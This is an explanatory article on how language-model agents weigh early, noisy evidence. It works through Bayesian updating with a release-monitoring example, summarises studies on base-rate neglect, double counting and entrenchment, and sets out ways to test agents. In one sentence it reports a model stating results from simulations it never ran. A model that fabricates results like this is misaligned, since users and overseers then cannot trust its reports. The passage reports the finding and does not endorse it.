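# How AI Agents Weigh Early, Noisy Signals When Time Is Short

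## What an early signal is worth

An early signal is the first evidence to arrive on a question, such as an alert from a monitoring system, a first news report, or an interim result from an experiment. Later evidence may overturn it, but someone often has to decide before that evidence arrives. Operations engineers, doctors and traders have long worked this way. Software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of the same work. They too must judge how much a signal should change their beliefs and whether the resulting beliefs justify acting. The theory of how to update beliefs is old and fairly short, and a single incident is enough to explain it.

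### One alert after a release

A company releases new versions of its software many times a week, and 5% of these releases are faulty. A monitoring system checks each one for its first five minutes. It fires an alert for 80% of the faulty releases and 10% of the sound ones. If the alert fires for a new release, how likely is that release to be faulty?

Of 1,000 releases, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The alert fires for 40 of the faulty ones and 95 of the sound ones, so 40 of the 135 alerts are real, or about 30%. The monitor catches most faults, but most of its alerts are false because there are so many more sound releases than faulty ones.

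Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It works with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The starting point is the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs in comparable cases before anyone has seen a signal. Here that is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An alert is 80% probable after a faulty release and 10% probable after a sound one, so its likelihood ratio is 8. The rule multiplies the two:

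odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

8/19 = 1/19 × 8

Odds of 8 to 19 correspond to a probability of 8/27, again about 30%. A quiet five minutes is also evidence, because it has a 20% probability after a faulty release and a 90% probability after a sound one. That likelihood ratio of 2/9 lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to about 1.2%.

Many software teams already have the base rate, which they call the change failure rate. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, describes it as failed deployments compared with total deployments. Choosing which cases count as comparable is harder. If 15% of the releases that alter the database fail, the same alert on such a release warrants a 59% probability of failure. The false-alarm rate is even harder to get, because someone has to record which alerts were false.

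### Moving too far, or not far enough

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and that gives a scale on which to measure an agent's reaction. The economists Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, write the update with a weight *w*:

log-odds after = log-odds before + *w* × log(likelihood ratio)

The weight an agent gives a signal is its reaction coefficient, which is the change in the agent's log-odds divided by the change that the likelihood ratio warrants. A coefficient of 1 is correct, a higher one means the agent overreacts, and a lower one means it underreacts.

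In natural log odds, the release starts at −2.94 and the alert should add 2.08. An agent that answers 80% has moved by 4.33, to +1.39, so its coefficient is about 2.1. An agent that answers 10% has moved by 0.75, to −2.20, so its coefficient is about 0.36. The alert warranted a sixfold rise in the estimate, so the second agent underreacted even though it doubled its own.

Percentage points are a poor measure of a signal's worth because the same signal can add more or fewer points depending on the starting probability. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises a probability of 5% to 30%, a gain of 25 points, but raises 50% to 89%, a gain of 39. On the log-odds scale, the two increases are equal.

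The coefficient describes an answer but does not identify the mistake behind it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) splits the update into a weight on what the model already believed and a separate term for the new evidence. Kawada and Kellis gave models arithmetic problems together with a candidate answer from a tool or a user. All nine models in that test carried forward only 0.20 to 0.65 of their prior log-odds, whereas a rational reasoner would carry forward all of them. The models kept less when the candidate came from a tool than when a user stated the same value.

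Suppose an agent treated the release this way, with a weight of 0.4 on the base rate and a perfect reading of the alert. It would answer 71%, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 1.85. From the answer alone, the agent would seem to have exaggerated the alert, but it actually gave the base rate less than half its proper weight. The arithmetic experiments do not show whether models treat a base rate they are given like a hunch of their own.

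### Why 80% is tempting

An agent that answers 80% has mistaken the monitor's hit rate, which is the probability of an alert given a fault, for the probability of a fault given an alert.

People readily treat a signal's accuracy as the probability that it is right, ignoring the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) examines the classic demonstration, the cab problem, at length. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a night-time accident says that the cab was Green. A court finds that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was Green is 41%, but across three studies with 147 people, the median answer and the most common answer were both 80%.

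A witness who is right 80% of the time overall may be right less often when naming a particular colour. Here the witness named the rare colour, Green. Blue cabs mistaken for Green (17% of all cases) are more common than Green cabs correctly identified (12%), so the identification is more likely to be wrong than right. Bar-Hillel calls the mistaken argument seductive because it reasons directly from the witness's 80% accuracy to an 80% chance that this identification is right.

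In the cab problem, two different errors both give 80%. One is to quote the witness's accuracy as the answer, and the other is to weigh the testimony correctly but start from even odds. In the release case, these errors give different answers. Starting from even odds and applying the likelihood ratio of 8 gives 89%, while an agent has to leave out the false-alarm rate as well as the base rate to reach 80%.

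Bar-Hillel doubted that people neglect base rates only because case evidence is vivid and statistics are dull. She gave people a problem that had no witness, only two dry statistics. It said that 80% of young adults are married and that suicide is three times as common among those who are single, then asked what share of the suicides were single people. The median answer was 75%, which uses the ratio of three and ignores the base rate. The correct answer is 43%. She proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case and let the most relevant item override the rest.

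Language models can do the Bayesian calculation, at least when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein families with made-up names and gave models the prior probabilities, the exact distributions and a series of test results. Five models that had to answer without reasoning first ended with over 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning switched on, the three models that offered it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B-it matched the ideal agent throughout. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported results from simulations it had never run. When given a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation.

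So a capable model can now do the multiplication if it has the inputs and the time. During an outage it may not have the time, and it may not have the inputs either, because alerts don't include percentages like "80% and 10%".

### A second alert

Two minutes later another alert fires. If it comes from a different monitor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first monitor's, the rule applies again. The odds go from 8/19 to 64/19 and the probability rises to about 77%.

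Now suppose the second message is the original alert, re-sent to another channel. It would have arrived whether the release was faulty or sound, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. An agent that mistakes the copy for confirmation raises its estimate to 77%.

Most real monitors fall in between. Two checks may look at different measurements but run on the same overloaded server, so a brief problem there sets off both. If the second alert counts for half as much as an independent one on the log scale, the probability is 54%.

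In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how the value of further reports from one source falls as their errors become more correlated. In their set-up, two sources each issue three reports on a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. When the errors of one source's reports are independent, the second and third agreeing reports each add as much as the first. At a correlation of 0.3, the second adds 53% as much as the first and the third adds 18%. At 0.6, they add 24% and 3%.

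They then gave 2,976 such cases to four models. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as nearly three independent ones. GPT-6 Luna, running without reasoning, moved from its starting point by only 0.283 of what the evidence warranted, a fraction that is effectively a reaction coefficient.

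The two large models earned their near-perfect scores with a prompt that stated every parameter, including the correlation. In an exploratory follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. No reader could have recovered the exact number from the description, so this is hardly a failure of reasoning. But the follow-up is closer to a real incident, where an agent rarely knows how two monitors' errors are related.

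### Four properties that are easy to confuse

*Salience* is how much a signal stands out. Sirens, red banners and capital letters all increase it. Salience isn't a term in Bayes' rule, so a loud alert is worth exactly as much as a quieter one with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

*Reliability* is how often a source is right across all the cases it handles. The release monitor is right about 90% of the time, counting the sound releases it doesn't flag. A monitor that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be right 95% of the time.

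*Strength* is how far a particular signal should move belief. Augenblick and colleagues define it as the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, so a single monitor can send signals of different strengths, such as 2.08 for an alert and 1.50 for silence in the example. An alert's strength depends on the monitor's false alarm rate as well as its hit rate. If a monitor catches 80% of faults, its alert has a likelihood ratio of 40 when it misfires on 2% of sound releases, and of 2 when it misfires on 40%.

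Two alerts are *independent* if, once you know whether the release is faulty, knowing that one fired doesn't help you predict whether the other will. Knowing how good each monitor is isn't enough to tell whether their alerts are independent.

Language models often judge whether reports are independent by their surface features. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false claims about invented people, supported either by one news report or by three identical reprints from different outlets. With three reprints instead of one report, the share of claims accepted as true rose from 21% to 90% for phi4, a small Microsoft model, and from 6% to 71% for Meta's even smaller Llama 3.2. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance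 from 76% to zero. Without a note, Gemini accepted every claim when the three reports differed in wording, although reports can be reworded and still come from one source. The confusion is therefore not limited to small models, but all of these models are well behind the current best, so the rates are a poor guide to what a leading model would do today.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, when asked directly, could tell an independent study from a second paper on the same clinical trial in ten out of ten attempts, in each of three sets of papers. In separate calls that asked it to weigh the evidence, it gave the second paper too much credit five times out of five. In later sets, the error appeared in four calls out of five, and an instruction to group the papers by study removed it. The samples are tiny, but the large difference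 suggests that testing whether a model can recognize a second paper on the same trial doesn't reliably show whether it will discount that paper.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters usually grade probabilities by calibration. An agent is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns 30%, about 30% turn out to be true. They also use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over cases. Lower is better. If *b* is the correct probability given the evidence and *q* is the agent's answer, the expected score is

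*b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

The first term is uncertainty that nobody could have removed, and the second is the penalty for differing from the correct probability. After the release alert, the correct answer of 30% has an expected score of 0.21. The agent that says 10% has an expected score of 0.25, and the agent that says 80% has an expected score of 0.46.

The formula can also measure the harm from well-meant advice. Shao and colleagues tried a common remedy for duplicated evidence, an instruction to count each source only once. The instruction is exactly right when the reports are pure copies. But when the reports were independent, it made Opus and Sol discard good evidence, which raised their expected Brier score by 0.044 on top of an unavoidable 0.133, an increase of about a third.

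An agent can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the monitor. If 5% of releases are faulty, it only has to predict 5% for every release. Its reaction coefficient is then zero, but its Brier score is only slightly worse, at 0.048 compared with 0.038 for an agent that uses the alerts correctly, because most releases trigger no alert and have no fault.

A less obvious case matters more in practice. Take two services with equal numbers of releases, each with a 5% fault rate and a monitor that catches 80% of faults. One monitor gives false alarms on 10% of sound releases and the other on 2%, so the chance that a release is faulty after an alert is 30% on the first service and 68% on the second. An agent that cannot tell the monitors apart, but has learned from experience how alerts turn out overall, will estimate 41% after any alert. A calibration chart would show no error, because 41% of all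 releases that trigger an alert are faulty. Yet the agent overreacts to the noisy monitor, with a coefficient of 1.25, and underreacts to the good one, with a coefficient of 0.70. Filbry and colleagues call calibration an "external and orthogonal criterion" to the internal coherence of beliefs, and for much the same reason tests of updating have to look at how an agent responds to particular signals.

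### How evidence reaches a language-model agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the simple form as alternating calls to the model and to tools. The model requests a log file or a database query, a program returns the result, and the model uses it to generate the next request. Apart from what the model learned in training, all the information it has about a given incident is in its context, which is the text it has as input at that moment.

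*ARGUS* (2026) describes such an agent for incidents on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The agent is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses the alert, the team's written procedures and similar past incidents. It sends the engineer on call a short brief that names a root cause and gives the source of each piece of evidence. The past incidents are the closest thing it has to a base rate, and they could easily mislead it. If an archive holds only confirmed incidents, it omits the 95 false alarms in every 1,000 releases, and an agent that searches it for similar alerts will find that nearly all of them were real.

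*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers, points out that tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning all accumulate in an agent's context. The same alert can therefore appear as the original message, in a colleague's question about it, and in the agent's own note that the release looks faulty, but the likelihood ratio for all three together is still 8.

A wrong early reading can do harm even when the agent eventually finds the right cause. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows an agent through eight real incidents over ten days. Its final diagnosis was never wrong, but it often announced a cause, shipped a fix and then had to withdraw it, and each wrong guess required another production deployment. Whether a 30% chance of a fault justifies rolling back a release depends on how much harm would come from rolling back a good release and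 how much from keeping a faulty one.

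## How to measure overreaction and underreaction

The release alert was easy to grade because the example supplied its hit rate and false-alarm rate, along with the base rate. Testers have those numbers when they write the cases themselves, but they usually don't when they use real news stories or outages, so they have to look for signs of misjudgment in how an agent's answers change over time.

### When the tester knows the likelihoods

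With all three numbers, the tester can use Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability after the signal, called the posterior, and from it a reaction coefficient for each answer. But the tester can't tell from the coefficient alone whether the agent neglected the base rate or gave the alert too much weight.

The earlier agent, agent A, answered 71% because it gave the base rate only 0.4 of its proper weight. Agent B also answers 71%, but it uses the base rate correctly and exaggerates the alert. Their answers differ after five minutes without an alert, when the correct answer is 1.2%. Agent B answers 0.3%, while agent A answers 6.4%. Agent A's answer is above the 5% base rate it was given, even though the absence of an alert is evidence that the release is sound.

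*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) presents a model in which people who neglect the base rate can appear to overreact to news, yet hold beliefs that are too moderate on average. In the model, they may also lose confidence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence for it.

A regression that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 separates the two faults. It fits one equation to many answers:

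log-odds after = *a* + *c* × log-odds before + *d* × log(likelihood ratio)

For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, *a* is 0 and both *c* and *d* are 1. If *c* is below 1, the agent neglects the base rate. If *d* is above 1, the agent overweights the signal. The constant *a* measures any general lean towards yes or no. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports both base-rate neglect and overweighting of the signal for the participants in one experiment, with a *c* of 0.681 and a *d* of 2.196.

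The method works only if the base rate varies from case to case. If every release has a 5% base rate, the regression can't separate *c* from *a*. With a base rate of 50%, A correctly answers 89% after an alert, while B answers 98%. The method needs at least two base rates and two signal strengths.

An answer of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the tester has to limit answers to a range chosen in advance, such as 0.1% to 99.9%. The "log-odds before" should come from a base rate that the tester states. If the tester instead asks the agent for its prior, random error in that answer biases *c* towards zero, and a perfectly rational agent appears to neglect its prior.

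### When nobody knows the likelihoods

A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. A tester can check for this property even though nobody can say how much more probable a given news story is if a bill will pass than if it will fail.

In the release example, the agent's belief is 5% before monitoring starts. An alert, which has a 13.5% chance of occurring, would raise it to 29.6%, and silence, which has an 86.5% chance, would lower it to 1.2%. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their chances, equals the original 5%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, which gives the martingale test its name.

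He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the test into a single number, the slope *M* in a regression of each change on the belief that preceded it:

change in belief = intercept + *M* × belief before

*M* = Cov(change, belief before) / Var(belief before)

A rational agent's expected change in belief is zero whatever it currently believes, so the covariance and *M* are both zero. If *M* is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is entrenchment. If *M* is negative, beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle, as happens when an agent overshoots on each piece of news and later news corrects it. The slope misses some errors. An agent that adds ten points to every estimate has an *M* of zero because its error is all in the intercept, so a tester should report both the slope and the intercept.

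The other test, excess movement, asks whether an agent changes its mind more than it learns. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define it for a yes-or-no question with these quantities, where *p* is the agent's belief:

movement = sum of the squared changes in *p*

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

excess movement = movement − (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

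For a single step from *p* to *p*′, excess movement simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). A rational agent's *p*′ equals *p* on average, so this product averages zero.

In the release example, a correct agent's movement and reduction in uncertainty both average 0.0095. An alert raises uncertainty from 0.048 to 0.209, but silence is far more common and lowers it. If an agent answers 80% after an alert and handles silence correctly, its movement averages 0.077, while its uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.016.

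Augenblick and Rabin show that, with a correct prior and one signal, base-rate neglect and overweighting the signal both produce too much movement, and the opposite faults produce too little. The test therefore can't tell agent A from agent B. It also can't detect any error in a step that starts from 50%, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero, so an agent that moved from 50% to 75% every time would pass.

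They advise using the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take more than 300 releases at the correct agent's rate. A single case can still be informative if the agent keeps changing its mind. For a case that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, their simulations suggest that a rational agent's total movement exceeds about 1.31 only 5% of the time. Three swings between 15% and 85% would exceed that. No single case can prove that an agent moved too little, because a rational agent sometimes moves towards the answer in tiny steps.

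Both tests assume that the agent's starting beliefs match real frequencies. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to events that happen 70% of the time and 10% to events that happen 30% of the time, then weighs all later evidence perfectly. The evidence will move its beliefs back towards 50%, so the model will appear to overreact. A model whose first estimates are too close to 50% will appear entrenched for the same reason. Stating the base rates removes much of this problem, but a tester can rarely do that with real news.

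### Random error that looks like overreaction

Language models often give different numbers when asked the same question twice. Many studies also use a second model, a judge, to infer beliefs from a transcript, and the judge also makes errors. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such noise makes even a rational agent appear to overreact. Claude Opus 4.8 found this bias during a bug search, but the fix it proposed was incomplete.

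Suppose a reading happens to be too high. The recorded belief is then too high, and the recorded change to the next reading is too low by the same amount. Over many cases, high readings tend to fall and low readings tend to rise, even if the true beliefs never change. Akke and colleagues derive the slope that a tester will measure:

measured slope = (*C* − *σ*²) / (*V* + *σ*²)

Here *C* is the covariance between the true belief and its next true change, *V* is the variance of true beliefs, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. For a rational agent, *C* is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for its true beliefs and 0.1 for the noise, the measured slope is −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2. The agent appears to move a fifth of the way back toward the average belief at every step, even though it has made no mistake.

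Noise also inflates excess movement by 2*σ*² per step, because each change includes the errors of two readings. In the release example, noise of three percentage points would add 0.0018 to a correct movement of 0.0095, an increase of about a fifth.

To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues use the belief from one step earlier:

corrected slope = Cov(next change, earlier belief) / Cov(current belief, earlier belief)

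The error in the earlier reading appears in neither the current reading nor the next change, so it drops out of both covariances. The correction for excess movement uses an estimate of the noise from pairs of consecutive changes. A reading that is too high makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small, so noise pushes neighbouring changes in opposite directions, a pattern absent from a rational agent's true changes.

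Akke and colleagues checked both corrections on a simulated rational agent with added noise, over 300 artificial runs. The corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to +0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. They also worked when the simulated beliefs lay mostly near 0 or 1, where errors can't be symmetrical. After applying the corrections, Akke and colleagues found that models choosing biochemical experiments overreacted to results and did not entrench.

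The slope correction needs a reading from before the current one, which doesn't exist for the first report. A tester can work around this by asking for each belief twice, in separate copies of the context, and using the second reading in place of the missing one. The movement correction can remove real overreaction along with the noise, because an agent that overshoots and then reverses itself also makes opposite changes in a row. Repeated readings help here too, because their disagreement measures the noise directly.

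### Does the entrenchment finding survive?

In the study that introduced the Martingale Score, He and colleagues found entrenchment in almost every setting they tested. They asked models about forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, all far behind current models.

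Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It received no system prompt, a system prompt to think critically, or a system prompt to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o then read each transcript and assigned a probability to every step.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. At a slope of 0.037, two beliefs that start 60 points apart move another 2.2 points apart with each step. The prompt urging critical thinking made little difference overall. Debate seemed to help with forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

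All three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning came from paper reviews, under the prompt that told models to defend their existing belief. That prompt should have produced the strongest entrenchment, so either the models or the judge behaved unexpectedly.

Independent noise can't explain the positive slopes, because it pushes the measured slope down. If the measured slope is positive, *C* must be larger than *σ*², and the true slope, *C*/*V*, must be larger than the measured one, so correcting for the noise strengthens the finding. For example, if noise made up 5% of the variance in the readings, a measured slope of 0.037 would mean a true slope of about 0.09.

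Errors that carry over from one step to the next are a bigger threat. GPT-4o filled in all the beliefs for a transcript in a single response, so its earlier numbers could influence its later ones. A constant error would only shrink the slope. But if GPT-4o grew more emphatic as it read more of a one-sided argument, that drift would be measured as entrenchment in the other model, and the correction would not remove it. GPT-4o also supplied the starting belief, because its instructions asked for its own view before the first step. He et al. compared GPT-4o with two human raters and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but those checks covered only 20 and 18 problems.

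The models also received no outside evidence while they reasoned step by step. The result suggests that reasoning strengthened their first view, which is different from ignoring a second alert. This could be harmless if their first guesses were too cautious and reasoning corrected them. The forecasting results count against that, because the combinations with larger slopes had worse Brier scores. At a slope of about 0.04, the forecasts did worse than answering 50% every time.

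### Comparing a model with a human crowd

When the correct update is unknown, a tester can compare a model's update with how far human forecasters moved on the same news. EvolveCast, a test of how models revise forecasts, makes this comparison.

The comparison between a model's update and the crowd's has to use log-odds. Suppose a report moves the crowd from 40% to 55% and a model from 10% to 25%. Both rose by 15 points, but the model moved 1.8 times as far in log-odds. To match the size of the crowd's update, it should have moved only to about 17%.

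People are an imperfect standard, however. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty could justify, so a model that copied a typical forecaster's moves would overreact. Some of that excess may be noise in the forecasters' answers, and averaging over a crowd should remove part of it. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as the reduction in uncertainty justified, once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

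Timing can also make a correct response look like an overreaction. If the crowd has already heard the news from another source, it will barely react to the article the model reads, so the model will react more than the crowd does.

### Using the model's own likelihoods

A tester who has neither true likelihoods nor a crowd can take the likelihoods from the model itself. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.

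In one of their examples, a speaker names a favourite author. The researchers measured the probabilities the model assigned to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare", first with no further information and then after the speaker had said "I prefer reading social observers". The change in the log-odds between the two authors is the observed update. The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to the words "social observers" if the favourite was Austen and if it was Shakespeare. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is the expected update. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such comparisons.

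They calculated it for models from five families, which had up to about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text. In the results listed by size, the coefficients ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models generally scored higher.

A correlation doesn't change when every update is scaled by the same factor. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would have a coefficient of 1, and so would one that always moved three times too far. The slope of observed on expected updates does depend on their size, and for the same models it was only 0.30 to 0.48. In the GPT-2 family, the larger model was more Bayesian by the headline measure, with a coefficient of 0.60 compared with 0.48, but its slope was 0.33 compared with 0.35, so its updates were slightly further from the right size.

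Imran and colleagues considered measuring the average squared error between the expected and actual updates, but rejected it because a model that gave every word the same probability would get a perfect score. Its expected and actual updates would both always be zero. Reporting the correlation together with the slope avoids this problem. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) reported both in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* for models playing repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for beliefs read from the model's internal activity started near 1 and fell below it as the game went on, which means the model came to underreact.

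A slope below 1 does not prove underreaction, because the expected updates are measured with noise, which flattens the slope. Even a perfect result shows only that a model is consistent with itself. If an agent thinks the release monitor falsely flags 2% of sound releases when the true figure is 10%, it will answer 68% after an alert, which is correct given its own likelihoods. Measured against the true likelihoods, its reaction coefficient is 1.8, an overreaction.

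### Outcomes, leaks and what counts as a belief

Grading each early belief against the final outcome can reward the wrong agent. If the release turns out to be faulty, the agent that answered 80% after the alert gets a Brier score of 0.04, where lower is better, and the agent that gave the correct answer, 30%, gets 0.49. The correct agent scores better on average when the test includes false alarms in their true proportion, but the agent that exaggerates scores better if more than about 55% of the alerts in the test are real. A test built from a company's archive of confirmed outages would be well above that threshold. Where the exact posterior is known, it is a better standard because it doesn't depend on how each case happened to turn out.

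Training data that includes reports on how an event ended can also distort the results. The model may dismiss a false first report and accept a true one immediately because it remembers the outcome, and a tester could mistake that memory for judgment. He and colleagues looked for questions whose answers emerged after the models' training data ended. Akke and colleagues replaced the names of chemicals with generic labels, and in another version with the names of cars, trees and birds. They also dropped one dataset from their main results because the models had evidently memorised it. Engineers write reviews of outages after they know the cause, so the wording can reveal the answer. A test should use the logs and messages as they stood at the time.

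Testers also have to decide what counts as a model's belief. The simplest choice is the number it states. Another is the probability it gives "yes" relative to "no" as its next word, expressed as log-odds. In *Represented but misread* (2026), base models, which have only learned to predict text, shifted these log-odds by 6% to 51% of the correct amount when told the base rate. But they placed only about half of their total probability on the two answer words, so it is doubtful that the ratio expresses a belief at all. A third option is to infer the belief from the model's internal activity. Sobotka and colleagues trained linear classifiers on this activity, and in four of five tasks the classifiers recovered hidden facts about a game more accurately than the model's own statements did.

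A model's actions also reveal its beliefs, which may differ from the probability it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for a probability of illness and, in a separate context, for a decision to diagnose the patient, rule out the illness or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had used, adding the decision to it would not improve a prediction of whether the patient was ill. Adding the decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, reducing error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The test needs no assumption about how a model values each outcome, so it would work for an agent whose priorities are unclear.

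Asking an agent for its belief too often can change the answer. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question repeatedly in one context, and its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. An agent asked for its belief after every alert might therefore change its estimate because of the questions rather than the alerts. The tester can avoid this by asking each question in a copy of the context and then discarding the copy.

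### A test for an incident agent

A good test of an agent that handles outages can use the release monitor from the running example, with invented services so the agent can't answer from memory of a real incident. The agent receives the base rate and each monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate, then a series of reports. Every condition below has a known correct answer.

| Condition | Correct belief in a fault | Sign of a problem |
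|---|---|---|
| The same first alert, with a base rate of 5% or 50% | 30% or 89% | The two answers are too close together |
| One alert and one quiet monitor, in either order | 8.6% in both orders | The final answer depends on the order |
| A second message that is a copy, or an independent alert | 30% or 77% | The copy raises the estimate |
| The same first alert, later confirmed or overturned | 30% at that point in both cases | The answers differ before later evidence arrives |

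The tester should pair each of the two base rates with both strong and weak monitors, and include silence as well as alerts, so that the Grether regression can separate neglecting the base rate from exaggerating the signal. If an agent's answers scatter around its usual rule by about one unit of log-odds, four hundred first reports, half alerts and half silence, would be enough to estimate the weight on the signal to within about 0.06.

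To randomise the order, the tester draws a set of independent reports for each case and gives the same set to fresh copies of the agent in different sequences. The correct final belief is the same for every copy. If copies that received the alert first finish at 20% and those that received it last finish at 5%, early reports have too much influence.

True and false first reports should come in matched pairs with identical wording. The agent can't tell them apart at that stage, so any consistent difference in its answers means the test has leaked the outcome. If two quiet monitors follow a false alert, the estimate should fall from 30% to 8.6% and then to 2%. If two more independent alerts follow a true one, it should rise from 30% to 77% and then to 96%. Running both paths shows whether an agent drops a wrong first impression as readily as it builds on a right one.

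Matching creates a statistical problem, because half of the first alerts in the test are real and only 30% would be in practice. This affects the martingale test, excess movement and Brier scores, so for those the tester has to weight each case by how often it would occur in practice. The regression isn't affected, because it takes the reports as given. With a 5% base rate, real alerts make up 4% of all releases and false alerts 9.5%, so a case with a false alert should count for more than twice as much as one with a real alert. Silent first reports need their own weights, 1% for faulty releases and 85.5% for sound ones.

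Before the first report and after every one, the tester pauses the run and makes three copies of the context. In two of them, the tester asks the agent for the probability of a fault and compares the answers to measure noise. In the third, the tester asks whether the agent would now roll back the release, gather more evidence or leave it alone. The instructions should state the possible harm from each choice. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether an unnecessary rollback came from a mistaken belief or a reasonable fear of downtime. The original run then continues without any of these questions in its context.

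This version fixes the reports in advance, so every agent sees the same evidence. In a real incident, an agent chooses which logs to read, and a rollback may destroy the evidence needed to tell whether the rollback was necessary. A second version of the test should let the agent choose its checks and carry out its decisions. The tester can still compute the correct belief for each run from the reports the agent obtained, and can also see which useful checks the agent didn't make.

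## Weak signals and strong signals

An agent's reaction coefficient may differ between weak and strong signals. People tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, so the bias a test shows will depend on the strength of the monitors it uses. Economists have measured this pattern in experiments and in market prices. It is less certain whether language models share it. That seems to depend on whether they are given the strength of the evidence as a number or have to judge it themselves.

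### From faint hints to near-proof

Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. If a signal is correct 70% of the time, belief in the state it indicates should rise from 50% to 70%. People changed their beliefs too little when the signal was correct at least two-thirds of the time, and too much when it was correct less than 60% of the time. In between, they were about right. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were.

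Earlier experimenters had mostly concluded that people underreact to signals, but they had hardly tested weak ones. A 2019 survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin lists more than 500 conditions from such experiments, and the signal was correct at least 60% of the time in every one.

If *S* is a signal's strength, the absolute value of its log likelihood ratio, then the strength people perceived on average was roughly

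perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76

Dividing by *S* gives a reaction coefficient of 0.88 × *S*^−0.24, which falls as signals get stronger.

| How often the signal is correct | Reaction coefficient | Answer, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.9 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 76% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 92% |

Weak signals are common, so even errors of one percentage point add up. Suppose ten independent hints, each correct 55% of the time, all suggest that a release is faulty. Together they have a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, which should raise the probability of a fault from a 5% base rate to 28%. Someone who overreacts to each hint in turn, as the formula predicts, will reach 41%. If a single alert provided the same total evidence, that person would reach only 19%. The 41% prediction is probably too high for hints that arrive together, because Augenblick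 and colleagues also found that people underreact to the number of signals they see.

The same misjudgment affects which evidence people seek. When participants could buy up to three signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

### A noisy sense of strength

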